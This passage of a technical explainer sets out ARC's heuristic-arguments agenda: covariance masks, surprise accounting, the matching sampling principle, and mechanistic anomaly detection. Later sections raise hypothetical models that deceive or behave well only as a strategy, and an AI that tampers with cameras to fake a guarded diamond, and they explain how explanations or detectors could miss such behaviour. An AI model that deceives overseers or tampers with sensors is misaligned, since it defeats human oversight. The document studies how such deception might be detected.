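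Some masks can't be scored because they leave a matrix that no Gaussian can have, and so no density to calculate. Dropping a single covariance can be enough to cause this, as in the three-variable example.

The search uses sampled outputs, although the aim is a mechanistic estimate. This is consistent with the ARC researcher's June 2026 post, which allows random choices about which parts of a system to examine closely, provided the estimator never assumes that the unexamined parts resemble the examined ones. The samples only help to choose the pairs, and the estimator still deduces their covariances from the weights.

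### When a correlation is worth its price

Suppose the target is a pair of Gaussian activations, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is ρ. Tracking the correlation reduces the surprise by an average of

½ log₂(1/(1 − ρ²)) bits per sample.

This is 0.322 bits when ρ is 0.6 and 0.00725 bits when ρ is 0.1. If each tracked pair costs one bit, the first correlation pays for itself after 4 samples and the second after about 138. The smallest correlation worth tracking therefore depends on N:

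| Samples | Smallest correlation worth one bit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.866 |
| 4 | 0.541 |
| 100 | 0.117 |
| 10,000 | 0.012 |

The choice of N can change most of the mask. In the first layer of a random network of width 256, correlations between neurons are typically about 1/16. If we judge each pair separately, about 6% of pairs are worth tracking with N = 100 samples and about 85% with N = 10,000.

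The theory does not determine N, because a network with continuous inputs has no counterpart to the 256 cases of ARC's Boolean circuit. The author's formula averages the surprise over the samples instead of summing it, which is equivalent to setting N = 1. With a penalty of one bit per pair, only correlations above 0.866 are then worth tracking. The author finds the definition unsatisfying, partly because it leaves the number of samples unspecified.

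Using information gain as the penalty removes the dependence on N but creates a worse problem, because we can no longer use the score to choose between the masks. Let Q be the Gaussian that treats the two activations as independent. The information gain from tracking their correlation is the average of log₂ P(x | π) − log₂ Q(x). Adding the average remaining surprise, −log₂ P(x | π), leaves the average of −log₂ Q(x), which does not depend on π. With ρ = 0.6, the total is 4.09 bits per sample whether or not we track the correlation. For every value of ρ, the penalty for tracking the correlation equals the reduction in surprise.

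In a network, the information gain from tracking a correlation and the resulting saving do not cancel exactly, because the gain covers the hidden layers while the saving counts only the output. This difference makes tracking look worse. Suppose two activations in a hidden layer each have variance 1, their correlation is ρ = 0.6, and the output is their sum. The output's variance is 3.2, but an estimator that ignores the correlation calculates 2. Correcting this saves 0.094 bits per output, less than the information gain of 0.322 bits in the hidden layer. If the output is instead the difference of the two activations, the saving is 0.228 bits, which is still less than the information gain.

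This follows from the data processing inequality, by which passing two distributions through the same function cannot make them easier to tell apart. If the estimator carries its distribution to the output without further error, the improvement from an exact description of the hidden layer is never larger than the penalty for it, so it cannot beat the empty mask. We could avoid this by counting the information gain only once and adding up the improvement over N samples, but then the result depends on N again. After many failed attempts to relate information gain to description length, the author doubts that information gain is a reasonable penalty.

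### Choosing a basis with fewer correlations

The number of covariances an estimator needs also depends on the coordinates it uses. Take the two activations x₁ and x₂ with correlation 0.6, and replace them with

u = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and v = (x₁ − x₂)/√2.

These have variances of 1.6 and 0.4 and a covariance of 0. The empty mask now describes the pair exactly, because the estimator always keeps the variances.

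The author expects something similar in trained networks. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has neurons, and each feature corresponds to a direction involving many neurons. Individual neurons would then be strongly correlated while features would be closer to independent, so a presumption of independence would need fewer exceptions for features than for neurons.

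However, the search also has to penalize the new basis. Every covariance matrix has a rotation that makes all its covariances zero, so a search that could rotate without penalty would never need to track a pair. Specifying a rotation of d neurons takes d(d − 1)/2 angles, exactly the number of pairs it eliminates. A learned basis is therefore an improvement only if it has a short description or also removes higher-order interactions. The author says a basis is worth learning when the surprise it saves outweighs the penalty for specifying it, but has no common unit for comparing the two.

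ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) describes a method of this kind. It represents a layer's activations as a weighted sum of feature directions, with each weight drawn independently from its own distribution. The method resembles a sparse autoencoder, which learns to describe activations using a few active features at a time. Sparse autoencoders usually learn from sampled activations, but this method starts from the estimated distribution of one layer and fits the features of the next. It minimises a bound on the KL divergence between the two descriptions, and it can calculate that bound without sampling, so in principle it can account for events too rare to appear in any sample.

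### Spending detail where it affects the output

ARC uses "capacity allocation" to mean making an explanation detailed only where the detail matters for the behaviour being explained.

The mask score does some of this automatically. Suppose two hidden neurons have a correlation of 0.9 but no effect on the output. Tracking their correlation uses one bit and saves none, so the search leaves it out. If we instead scored the mask on how well it describes the hidden layer, tracking the same correlation would save 1.2 bits per sample, and the search would include it.

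The author also considers fitting a Gaussian to sampled activations in each layer separately, which is simpler than carrying covariances forward. But the estimate of the output then doesn't use the hidden layers. The author suggests adding a penalty when one layer's Gaussian disagrees with what the previous layer's Gaussian implies. The fitted covariances would still come from samples, and the ARC researcher's rule forbids inferring that two neurons are correlated because they were correlated in 100 sampled runs.

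*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) introduced quadratic logit decomposition. This method is another form of capacity allocation, since it models only the network's final vector.

A score based on average surprise gives little weight to rare events, even when they are the reason for the analysis. ARC gives the example of a "lethality" feature, which might be very informative about the chance of a catastrophe but almost uninformative about ordinary inputs. Learning this feature would barely reduce average error, so a method that minimises average error may not learn it. ARC wants a loss function that is more sensitive to such features, and calls finding one a major open question.

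One idea is to attach a catastrophe detector to the network and explain only why the detector rarely fires. According to *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, written by a former ARC researcher, nobody had a plan for tracing the detector's signal back to the relevant parts of the network. He also worried about explanations that include connections the model hasn't learned. A model may have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without learning that gravity connects the two. If the score rewards unifying these facts, the search could use its whole budget rediscovering Newton's theory and never reach the part of the model that matters for safety.

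In a 2026 comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, an ARC researcher wrote that ARC no longer expects to need anything like capacity allocation to explain a computation. ARC now imagines a series of estimators with increasing computing budgets that all use the same argument, which is roughly the size of the network. The argument would describe the structure the network has learned, and the estimator would work out unimportant details when a question required them. The researcher still sees an allocation problem in deciding which facts about the training data to model. This plan would make the choice of a short mask less important, but no one has shown that it works on a trained network.

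### Optimising a mask

Trying every mask is impossible. A search that added the most useful pair at each step would stop immediately on the arithmetic circuit (z₁ + z₂)(1 + z₂), because none of the three necessary pairs helps without the other two.

One alternative is to replace each 0 or 1 with a weight between 0 and 1 that multiplies the covariance, so that gradient descent can adjust it. With weights m₁, m₂ and m₃ on the three pairs, the circuit's estimated mean is m₁m₂m₃. If all three weights start at 0, a small change to any one of them has no effect, so gradient descent also gets stuck. If they start at 1, lowering any of them makes the estimate worse, while the circuit's other 18 pairs can be removed without loss of accuracy. Starting with every covariance and removing the unnecessary ones is therefore safer. The search then has to track all of them at first, although the final estimate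 takes less computation.

The weights would still need rounding at the end. For the pair with correlation 0.6, the surprise is lowest when the weight is exactly 1 and hardly changes near that point, so a penalty proportional to the weight always pushes the weight somewhat below 1. The pair also gets a weight above zero after two samples, although tracking it in full does not reduce the total surprise by one bit until the fourth.

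The author also mentions optimising the means and covariances themselves instead of a mask. This makes the search continuous, but the argument then contains these values as well as the list of what to calculate, so the penalty on the argument has to account for the values too.

Even a well-designed search might not find good explanations in a large network. *Returning to ARC* (2026), by ARC's executive director, describes a bet that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it, so that gradient descent could find explanations as it finds networks. He puts the odds that this bet is right at less than 50-50.

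### A function compared with itself

No search can succeed if none of the available masks describes the mechanism. ARC gives an example with two layers. Let h be a complicated function that returns 0 or 1 equally often and looks random. The first layer takes an input x and outputs both x and y = h(x). The second layer calculates h(x) again and outputs 1 if the result equals y.

The network always outputs 1. But an estimator that describes each layer separately cannot capture the relation between x and y, so it treats y as a coin flip. It then treats the second layer's h(x) as another, unrelated coin flip, and estimates that y and h(x) agree half the time.

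A simpler function shows why masks cannot fix this. Let x consist of three independent fair coins x₁, x₂ and x₃ with values +1 and −1, and let h be their product. In the first layer, the coins and y = x₁x₂x₃ all have zero covariance with one another, so every mask gives the same description of the layer. The dependence between y and the coins appears only in the fourth-order cumulant κ(x₁, x₂, x₃, y), which is 1. With 100 coins, it would appear only at order 101.

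ARC hopes that an estimator could detect that the two layers perform similar calculations and represent h(x) as a single coin flip that both use. This requires a model of all the layers together. In a network with 50 layers of 1,000 neurons, allowing pairs from different layers makes the mask 50 times larger, from about 25 million pairs to 1.25 billion. Even then, the estimator would have to derive the covariance between the two copies of h from the weights. The forum post's author does not know how to build a joint model without sampling. A Gaussian fitted to sampled activations from every layer could include the correlation between the copies, but the author thinks it would lose the order of the network's calculations.

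A further problem is whether the estimator's joint distribution should include combinations of activations that no input can produce. If it does, the estimator will wrongly predict that a network that checks its activations for consistency sometimes finds an error. If it includes only possible combinations, it corresponds to some distribution of inputs, and the estimate is exactly right for those inputs. ARC shows that allowing only possible combinations is too restrictive. Suppose a function is equally likely to return 0 everywhere or to return 1 on just one of N inputs, and it is too hard to tell which. A sensible estimate of how often it returns 1 is 1/(2N), but an estimator that uses only possible activations cannot give that answer without finding the special input.

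For this reason, ARC suggests tracking moments that need not belong to any distribution, as long as the estimator has found no specific contradiction. An estimator can do this with a list of cumulants but not with the mask score, which requires a density.

### Terms that offset each other

A search for the mask that minimizes the objective can also omit mechanisms that it can describe. Interpretability researchers have found that removing some components of a network improves its performance. The forum post calls these negative components.

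Suppose three components affect a network's performance. A and C each raise it by 1, and B lowers it by 1, so the total is 1. The shortest argument that gives this total lists only A, because B and C cancel. Adding B alone makes the estimate worse, and adding both B and C makes the argument longer without improving the estimate. The search therefore leaves out B, so there is no reason to include C. The empty list for the four variables in the section on signed terms was also correct because the omitted terms cancelled.

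Interpretability researchers test an explanation for completeness by removing parts of it and checking whether the result still matches the network with the same parts removed. The test does not catch this omission, because removing A leaves a total of 0 both in the explanation and in the network, where B and C cancel.

Whether a search finds B also depends on the method. A search for components whose removal changes performance in either direction will find B. Using gradient descent to find the set of components that performs best favors leaving B out, and can produce a small circuit that outperforms the whole network.

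The author considers two remedies. The first is to run one search to raise the estimate and another to lower it, although Christiano and colleagues showed that such debates need not converge. The second is to explain the highest performance that any selection of components could give, which is 2 in the example, instead of the network's actual performance. We would find this maximum and then look for the smallest argument that accounts for most of it, which would include both A and C. This method assumes that the effects of components add up, and the author acknowledges that in general they do not.

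### Judging a single input

ARC originally wanted such arguments for mechanistic anomaly detection, which means recognising when a model produces a good result for an unusual reason. The proposed method is to find an argument that explains why the model's loss is low on trusted data, then use it to estimate the loss on a new input. If the actual loss is low but the estimate is high, something outside the argument must be responsible, and the detector flags the input.

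Leaving out B and C can hide a change in how the model achieves its performance. Suppose that on some new input, a fourth component D does what C normally does, so the performance is still 1. An argument with only A predicts this correctly, so the change goes undetected. An argument with A, B and C would predict 1 − 1 + 0 = 0, and the gap between this prediction and the actual performance would show that something had replaced C.

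Covariance propagation estimates averages, so it needs a version for individual inputs. The author suggests using Wick products. For two variables, the Wick product is the product of their deviations from their means, minus the average of that product. At a product gate y = uv, the estimate for one input is

μ(y) + μ(u)(v − μ(v)) + μ(v)(u − μ(u)) + the Wick product of u and v,

where the last term appears only if π includes the pair (u, v). The mean μ(y) likewise includes the covariance σ(u, v) only if π includes the pair.

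In the circuit (z₁ + z₂)(1 + z₂), u = 1 + z₂ has mean 1, v = z₁ + z₂ has mean 0, and their covariance is 1. On the input z₁ = 1, z₂ = 2, u and v are both 3, so the true output is 9. If π leaves out the pair {u, v}, the estimate is 0 + 3 + 0 = 3. If π includes it, the Wick product is 2 × 3 − 1 = 5, and the estimate is 1 + 3 + 0 + 5 = 9.

Including the pair makes the estimate exact for every input. A mask that included everything would reproduce the network exactly, so it would never flag an anomaly. Detection relies on π leaving out interactions that do not matter on the trusted data, so the search's penalty for including pairs affects which inputs are flagged.

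The author is unsure about this method, warns that the details may be wrong, and does not try to extend it to neural networks. The fallback is to use the estimated distribution directly and flag inputs whose activations have a low probability. For the two activations with correlation 0.6, this means calculating the squared distance from the mean, adjusted for the covariance. If the mask omits the correlation, the values (2, 2) and (2, −2) both have a squared distance of 8. If the mask includes it, the distances are 5 and 20, so only the second looks unusual.

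When the Gaussian is fitted to sampled activations, this is a standard method of outlier detection. Neyman (2023), in *Heuristic Arguments*, a talk on ARC's approach, describes two weaknesses of the method. It treats all directions in the activations as equally important, although some affect the model's behaviour far more than others, and it may miss an anomaly that is not a linear function of the activations. Neyman would look for outliers only among the features that explain the model's performance, such as the product of three activations.

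Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) provide some experimental evidence about the standard method in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained language models to answer correctly when the prompt contained certain names and to use a faulty rule when it contained others. They fitted detectors to easy questions with correct answers, then tested them on harder questions with new names of both kinds. The scores below are the probability that a detector ranks a random anomalous example above a random normal one, so guessing scores 0.5.

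| What the detector models | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, with all covariances | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Estimated effects on the output, with all covariances | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Sparse autoencoder features, treated as independent | Not reported | 0.729 |

The last row gives some support to the idea of a better basis. The sparse features did almost as well without any covariances as the activations did with all of them, although Johnston and colleagues had these features for fewer layers. The middle row tests a simple form of capacity allocation, since it describes each part of the network by its effect on the answer. This helped slightly on one model and hurt on the other.

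No detector worked on every task. On Llama, the average score across detectors was about 0.9 or higher on each arithmetic task but close to 0.5 on the others, including two where the model had clearly learned the faulty rule. The detectors all used statistics estimated from sampled activations, and none used a searched mask, so the study tests only the fallback.

Causal scrubbing, a method for testing interpretability hypotheses, offers a different language for arguments. It gives every path from the network's input to its output a separate copy of the input. In the version the author develops, each copy is replaced by a different random input by default, and an argument lists which paths must share an input and which must keep the real one. This handles the function that compares h(x) with itself, because an argument can require both calculations of h to use the same x, so the output is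 always 1. It also applies directly to a single input, by keeping the real input on the important paths and replacing the rest. But the estimate comes from running the altered network on samples, so it is not mechanistic, and the number of paths can grow exponentially with depth, whereas covariance propagation needs only one pass through the layers.

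## A trained output layer: building the explanation during training

A search that starts from a finished network has to recover structure that training built over many steps. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) proposes recording that structure in π as it forms. Its test case, one step beyond random networks, is a network with one very wide hidden layer in which training changes only the output weights.

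The network has n inputs, which are independent standard normals, and m hidden neurons. Neuron i has a row of random weights wᵢ and outputs Aᵢ = φ(wᵢ · x). The output layer combines these into a single number,

f(x) = v₁A₁ + v₂A₂ + … + vₘAₘ,

and applies another activation function to it. The task is again to estimate the mean output.

### Why low order stops being a guide

The rule for wide random networks leaves out high-order cumulants because random signs keep them small. The third-order cumulant of f, for example, is

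κ(f, f, f) = Σ vᵢvⱼvₖ κ(Aᵢ, Aⱼ, Aₖ),

a sum of m³ terms. If v is random, most of the terms cancel, but training can choose v so that they reinforce each other. N terms of equal size add up to about √N times one term if their signs are random, and to N times one term if their signs agree. With 1,000 hidden neurons, agreement could make the third-order cumulant up to 30,000 times larger, and the fourth-order cumulant up to a million times larger. ARC therefore does not expect cumulant propagation to work here, since the largest cumulants may not be those of low order.

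Suppose the hidden neurons use tanh and training brings f close to the product x₁x₂x₃, which a wide enough layer can approximate. This product has mean 0 and variance 1, like a standard normal, but its fourth cumulant is 24 and its sixth is 3,000. Its odd cumulants are all zero. If the final activation function is ReLU, the Hermite series from the section on wide random networks gives these estimates:

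| Cumulants of f in the estimate | Estimated mean output |
|---|---|
| Up to order 2 | 0.399 |
| Up to order 4 | 0.000 |
| Up to order 6 | 4.99 |
| True value | 0.254 |

Each additional order makes the estimate worse, even though every cumulant is correct. An ARC researcher has acknowledged that many of the series in this work never strictly converge, and that this matters more as the required accuracy rises. A polynomial output would avoid the problem. If the network returned f⁴, cumulants up to order four would give the exact mean, 24 + 3 = 27, while the variance alone would give 3.

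### Hermite coefficients as the argument

ARC's substitute describes the function f directly, instead of the joint distribution of the hidden neurons. A polynomial in many variables can approximate f well, and the coefficients of its degree-d part, in the Hermite basis, form a table with d indices, or tensor. ARC had run out of Roman and Greek letters and named these tensors after the Hebrew letter shin. Here they are S₁, S₂, S₃ and so on. If every row of first-layer weights has length 1, the entries of S₃ are

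S₃(a, b, c) = h₃ Σ vᵢ wᵢ(a) wᵢ(b) wᵢ(c),

where the sum runs over the hidden neurons and h₃ is the third Hermite coefficient of φ. For f = x₁x₂x₃, every tensor is zero except S₃, whose entry is 1 when a, b and c are 1, 2 and 3 in any order.

The cumulants of f can be computed by contracting these tensors. Contracting two tensors means linking them by an index, multiplying the entries that share a value of that index, and summing over all its values. The cumulant of order r is a sum over all the ways of linking r tensors into one connected network. For x₁x₂x₃, the fourth cumulant uses four copies of S₃, each with three links. In one arrangement, every copy has one link to each of the others, which contributes 6. In six other arrangements, the copies form a ring with alternating single and double links, and each arrangement contributes 3. The total is 6 + 6 × 3 = 24, which is the correct value.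 A trained network will usually have nonzero tensors of many degrees, so the sum has infinitely many terms.

In this scheme π contains the tensors themselves. Suppose there are 10 inputs and a million hidden neurons. The tensors up to degree five have 111,110 entries in all, far fewer than the million output weights. Calculating S₅ from the weights would take about as long as 10,000 runs of the network, because each hidden neuron contributes to 100,000 entries but needs only about 10 multiplications in a run. An estimator with a budget of 100 runs could not do that calculation, but it can easily read S₅ from π. According to ARC, π has room for all the necessary tensors as long as the estimator's budget, measured in runs, is smaller than the number of hidden neurons.

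ARC had not solved the other half of the problem, adding up the contractions. The estimator has time to approximate the sum by brute force if the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, but if the layer is only large, it needs a faster way to contract tensors and a way to recognise terms it can skip. ARC's idea is to use the operator norm, the most that a tensor can stretch a vector. A term can be large only if every tensor in it has a large norm, so the estimator can abandon a contraction as soon as it reaches a tensor with a small norm. ARC thought the finished algorithm might be slower than sampling in practice because of its complexity, or faster because its guarantee would cover the worst case and typical networks should be easier.

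ARC has since published the algorithm for wide random networks. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (2026) covers several other random problems, such as the number of solutions to a random logical formula. Neither result involves training. As of June 2026, ARC's blog listed no post devoted to the trained output layer. In a comment that year, an ARC researcher wrote that the group was studying tensor contraction as a problem in its own right, partly because harder networks seemed to need it.

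### The matching sampling principle

To decide whether such a method is good enough, ARC compares it with sampling. For a sampler, 1/ε² runs give an average squared error of ε² times the variance of the output. ARC conjectures that an estimator with the right π can always do as well, and calls this the matching sampling principle. In its first version, every type of network has an estimator, and every setting θ of the network's weights has an argument π, such that for every ε:

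- The length of π is at most a constant times the length of θ.
- The estimator takes at most a constant times as long as 1/ε² runs of the network.
- Its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the output.
- The estimator is mechanistic.

ARC limits the length of π mainly because it wants to learn π alongside θ, using a similar amount of compute per step. It also thinks it would be an outrageous coincidence if an object had much more structure than could be described in the object's own length.

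The first version has an obvious loophole, since π can simply contain the answer. A single number takes little space, and the estimator only has to copy it. To close the loophole, ARC gives the network two inputs, a context c and the usual x. Let X_c be the mean output over x when the context is c. The argument π may depend on the weights but not on c, and the requirement on error becomes

E[(G(X_c | π) − X_c)²] ≤ ε² E[Var(output | c)],

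where the outer means are over random contexts. If c has 100 bits, there are about 10³⁰ different answers, far too many for π to list. In a chess network, c could be a position and x the random choices of both players. A good π would then help to estimate the chance of winning from any typical position.

The requirement cannot cover every context. If the network treats c as a program and runs it, some contexts will be programs with structure that π, which comes before c, contains no information about. A requirement that holds only on average, however, allows a large error in a rare context, which may be the one that matters for safety. In a 2026 comment, an ARC researcher suggested that a very specific question, which takes k bits to pick out, may need another k bits of advice on top of π.

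#### Why a deduction might keep up with sampling

Suppose a Boolean circuit has 100 input bits and outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, while mean propagation predicts 50%. About 10,000 sampled runs would reveal the difference. ARC argues that a gap too large for chance must have a structural cause, and gives two examples. Several gates may share inputs, in which case π can include the resulting correlation. Or the output may depend on only 10 of the 100 bits and happen to be 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. That figure has no deeper explanation, so π should only list the 10 bits, and the estimator should try all the combinations.

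If the estimator is limited to 512 runs, it can check half of the combinations and count the rest as 50/50. Its expected squared error is about 1/8,000, compared with 1/2,000 for 512 random samples. The improvement is not dramatic, which is why ARC asks only that an estimator match sampling in the general case. ARC hopes for much larger gains on highly structured networks. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. An estimator that uses this independence can multiply three separate estimates, which take about three million samples in all. A sampler would need about 10¹⁸ runs to see one catastrophe.

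The principle is also relevant to better forms of sampling, such as the importance sampling that beat Wu and Hilton's methods on small language models. An ARC researcher has pointed out that we can treat any unbiased sampler as a network whose input x is the sampler's random numbers and whose mean output is the quantity we want. If the principle holds for this new network, some mechanistic estimator matches the sampler's error in the same time. The argument has a gap, because the principle allows a different estimator for each type of network.

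#### A second standard for explanations

This gives a second way to compare arguments, alongside surprise accounting. An argument π is better if it leads to a lower error than sampling with the same amount of compute. This standard measures compute in runs of the network, so nobody has to decide how many operations count as one bit. It also applies to networks with continuous outputs, where surprise accounting needs an arbitrary number of samples.

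One weakness of the principle is that it relies on the word "mechanistic", which ARC admits it cannot define. Sampling meets the other three conditions with an empty π, so the principle would be trivially true without the requirement that the method be mechanistic. ARC says its researchers have strong enough opinions about which methods qualify that the principle can guide their work, but an outsider could not settle a disputed case from the statement alone.

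### Building the explanation alongside the network

A good π is only useful if someone can find it, so ARC has a "train and explain" version of the principle. Let T be a training algorithm that turns a random seed into weights, where the seed fixes the starting weights and the order of the training data. ARC conjectures that for every T there is an explaining algorithm E that turns the same seed into π, takes at most a constant times as long as T, and, on average over seeds and contexts, makes the estimator as accurate as sampling.

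In practice, E would watch the training run and update π after each step. If E took as long as T, training would require twice as much computation in total, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe. The original principle is the special case in which T and E have unlimited time, so T can pick the worst weights and E can pick the most helpful argument.

For the trained output layer, E has to produce the tensors from a record of training, in time proportional to the length of that record. The tensors are sums weighted by the output weights v, so any change to v changes them by another sum of the same form. ARC believes it can learn the tensors in parallel with training but has not published a method. In the original problem, ARC treats the first-layer weights as random context, which π is not allowed to depend on, even though the tensors do depend on them. This version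 removes that inconsistency because E is given the seed and can use both sets of weights.

ARC's June 2026 post gives a reason to think that watching the training run is necessary. Most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, which means scrambling programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs that have the same size and compute the same function. If someone scrambled a network's weights this way, no efficient analysis of the finished weights could show which of two mechanisms produced its behaviour, but an observer of the training run could have noted the mechanism before the scrambling.

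The dependence on training creates a practical risk. David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, imagines a company that keeps refining a base model from 2024 instead of training new models from scratch. ARC would have missed most of the training. Matolcsi thought that ARC saw this as possibly fatal to its plans, and that ARC might have to ask the company to start again.

### Why π does not have to be verifiable

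The matching sampling principle does not require the estimator to check that π is true. A known algorithm produces π, and we can judge that algorithm by its average error. This is a large change from the 2022 framework, in which anyone could submit arguments and a selective list of them could mislead the estimator.

ARC gives two reasons for the change. The first is that a solution to the "train and explain" version already guarantees accuracy on average over training runs, and checking π would add nothing to that guarantee.

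The second is that some useful facts have no short proof. Suppose T draws a million random functions, each with 1,024 possible inputs and outputs of 0 or 1, and keeps the one with the highest average output. That average will be around 0.58, about five standard deviations above 0.5. E has access to the selection process and can report it, but no structure in the chosen function explains why its average is high. If the estimator ignores the report and has time for 100 runs, it can check 100 inputs and assume an average of 0.5 on the rest. Its squared error will be about 0.005, roughly twice the error from averaging 100 random samples. To match sampling, the estimator has to accept E's report without proof.

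ARC also considered requiring that the estimator be able to verify π, and concluded that this would multiply the time the estimator needs by the length of θ. The best of 2ᵏ random candidates lies roughly √k standard deviations from the average, so selecting among all settings of a k-bit θ can multiply the squared error by about k. For a network with a billion parameters, the estimator would need at least a billion times as long, which ARC does not consider feasible.

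These reasons are convincing when we know that E is sound. They don't explain how to establish soundness for a large model, since the conjecture states only that a suitable E exists.

### Facts that the weights cannot explain

Everything so far concerns inputs with a known distribution, such as standard normals, but real models learn from data. Matolcsi's main objection, made in a 2025 sequence of posts that ARC publicised, is that data contain facts no analysis of the weights could deduce. For example, the language model GPT-2 predicts "Obama" after "Barack". The full reason involves an election and the history behind it, none of which is in the network. An explanation of the network has to include the association without accounting for it. ARC calls such an association an empirical regularity.

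If an explanation may contain brute facts, we need a rule for which ones to allow. "The model behaves well whenever a prompt asks it to" is also a pattern in the data, but an explanation that assumes it won't help us detect a model that behaves well only as a strategy. Matolcsi feared that no language of explanations would let us treat a fact we should allow as basic while still breaking this one into its causes. He thought ARC kept postponing the question, and called it the project's most likely point of failure.

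Other objections have the same source. A model may solve problems by running code in a Python interpreter, so an explanation of its success must cover why the interpreter works. ARC answered that the explanation should contain as much about the interpreter as the model knows. Matolcsi could not see how to reconcile this with the aim of explaining the model's actual success rather than what it believes about that success.

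Explanations also often depend on somebody's goals. We expect food on a shop's shelves because competent employees want it there, even if we don't know how they get it there. But if an AI guards a diamond, we could explain the camera image by saying that the AI is competent and wants the cameras to show a diamond. This explanation works equally well whether the AI protects the diamond or tampers with the cameras. Matolcsi did not know how much of this kind of reasoning an explanation could safely contain.

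#### The replies

One commenter compared the problem with ordinary training. Gradient descent also determines which facts a model memorises and which it derives from something more general, and it does this by lowering a loss, without a rule. The commenter hoped that a suitable loss over explanations would settle these trade-offs in the same way. A fact would then count as basic only to the extent that training had made it so. Deception would not count as basic, because a model that deceives on purpose does so because of other things it has learned.

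Nobody has written down such a loss, and it would still have the capacity allocation problem of covering scheming that doesn't affect performance.

Another suggestion was to replace the real data with a generative network that turns random noise into realistic inputs, so that every statement about the model becomes a formal statement about a computation. ARC uses this approach in a footnote about a classifier of animal pictures. But training the generator requires real data, so the brute facts reappear as unexplained facts about the generator. An ARC researcher had first hoped to set the issue aside, but after discussing it with others he agreed that no realistic application to alignment could avoid it. He still thought it would be easier to address once ARC had a working notion of explanation for formal problems.

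By 2026, ARC aimed to explain every fact about a computation and to measure facts about the world. It had once been prepared to treat "a queen is worth nine pawns" as a brute fact, and an ARC researcher admitted that this was alarming, because "the model tells the truth" could then be a brute fact too. Under the new plan, the estimator has to deduce how much losing its queen lowers a chess network's chance of beating a particular opponent, and the result has to be more accurate than an estimate from playing games.

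Sampling is allowed for the data but not for the model. ARC's June 2026 post justifies the difference by pointing out that gradient descent has heavily optimised the model's parameters to look good, and possibly to fool us, while nobody has optimised nature's parameters this way. The exception is deliberately poisoned data.

The post's example is an input x that follows a normal distribution with a known variance and an unknown mean. We can estimate the mean from samples and then calculate the average of f(x) under the normal distribution with that mean. Let f(x) be 1 if x is above 3 and 0 otherwise, and let the true mean be 0 and the variance 1. For a large number of samples, this method has about one seventieth of the squared error of using the fraction of samples above 3. The improvement depends on the distribution being normal. With heavier tails, the estimate could be far too low, and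 the samples might not reveal the error.

For realistic data, ARC wants to learn a collection of facts that are as simple as possible and deduce the model's performance from them. "Obama follows Barack" is simple and corresponds to few parameters. "This model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model, because stating it precisely requires describing the model. Preferring simple facts would therefore allow the first and rule out the second. This is the best answer to Matolcsi so far, since it replaces a judgment about which facts to allow with a measure of complexity that could be calculated. ARC has not tested this approach and does not plan to until it can explain networks in purely formal settings.

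### Structure, randomness and compression

Extending the results on random networks to trained ones requires describing what training adds to the weights. ARC compares this to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, since every network starts with random weights, and the inductive step would be a rule that updates π after each gradient step.

ARC has described two forms that π could take. In the first, which is close to the original proposal, π would specify which higher-order cumulants have become important, and the estimator would track those in addition to the usual low-order ones.

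In the second, π describes a distribution of weights, and the trained weights could plausibly be a random draw from it. Wu and colleagues connect this to Terence Tao's dichotomy between structure and randomness. They suggest splitting the weights into a structured part, which training has selected to lower the loss, and a random part.

The structured part can be important even if it is hard to see in individual weights. Suppose a neuron has 10,000 inputs, all equal to 1. Each weight has a random part of about 0.01, with either sign, and a structured part of 0.0001, always positive. The random parts mostly cancel, so their sum is about 1 in absolute value, while the structured parts add up to exactly 1. An estimator that treated the weights as purely random would miss half of what determines the neuron's input, even though the structured part is only about 1% of each weight. Including the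 average weight in π, a single number, would correct this.

ARC's work on half-spaces shows how far this idea has progressed. The problem is to estimate the probability that a random vector x has a non-negative inner product with every one of k given vectors. ARC solved it for given vectors that point in independent random directions. It believed it had also solved, apart from some details, the case where they come from a normal distribution with one special direction. It had no general solution for normal distributions with arbitrary covariances, or for vectors chosen by a learning algorithm.

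A structured distribution is also a form of compression, because once we know it, we need fewer bits to specify the weights. In 2025 ARC sketched a plan based on this. Call a program efficiently compressible if a much shorter program can reconstruct it in time proportional to its length. The plan has two steps:

1. Find an estimator that works without any argument on programs that are not efficiently compressible. ARC hopes that a method that works on random programs will also work on these.
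2. For any other program, let π be its compressed form. The estimator checks that π really does reconstruct the program, and then applies the first estimator to π.

The idea behind the plan is that any structure that can mislead an estimator should also allow a shorter description. This kind of π would be easy to verify, unlike the tensors.

By May 2026, ARC no longer thought the plan worked quite as stated. A network might first apply a one-way function (easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse) to its weights and use only the result. The result could have a great deal of structure even though the weights look random, and a useful π would then have to compress the result. An estimator would therefore need a way to identify which intermediate quantities in a network to compress, and ARC has not explained how it would do this.

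If π becomes a compressed description of the weights, tracked cumulants change from being the explanation to being one tool that the estimator uses after reading π. This has already happened in the solved and half-solved cases. For wide random networks, the width and the required accuracy determine which cumulants to track, so π can be empty. For the trained output layer, π contains the coefficients of a function, and the estimator calculates cumulants from them. ARC still mentions a list of important cumulants as a possible form of advice. In ARC's June 2026 post, the researcher who favoured compression warned that continued failure to find even a good toy example would be a "huge red flag".

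### Christiano's return to ARC

Paul Christiano, who is again ARC's executive director, bases his plans in *Returning to ARC* on two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. Matolcsi is less sure and points to the Hadamard conjecture, which states that a Hadamard matrix exists for every size divisible by four. Such a matrix is a square table of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expected the conjecture to be true, but in 2025 ARC could find no simple argument for it. ARC therefore had to hold that either the conjecture was false or everyone had overlooked a simple reason for it to be true.

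The second and riskier bet from the previous section is that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it. "Train and explain" depends on it because E gets about as much time as T. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. Matolcsi put the chance near zero, and recalled that his colleagues usually said 10 to 20%.

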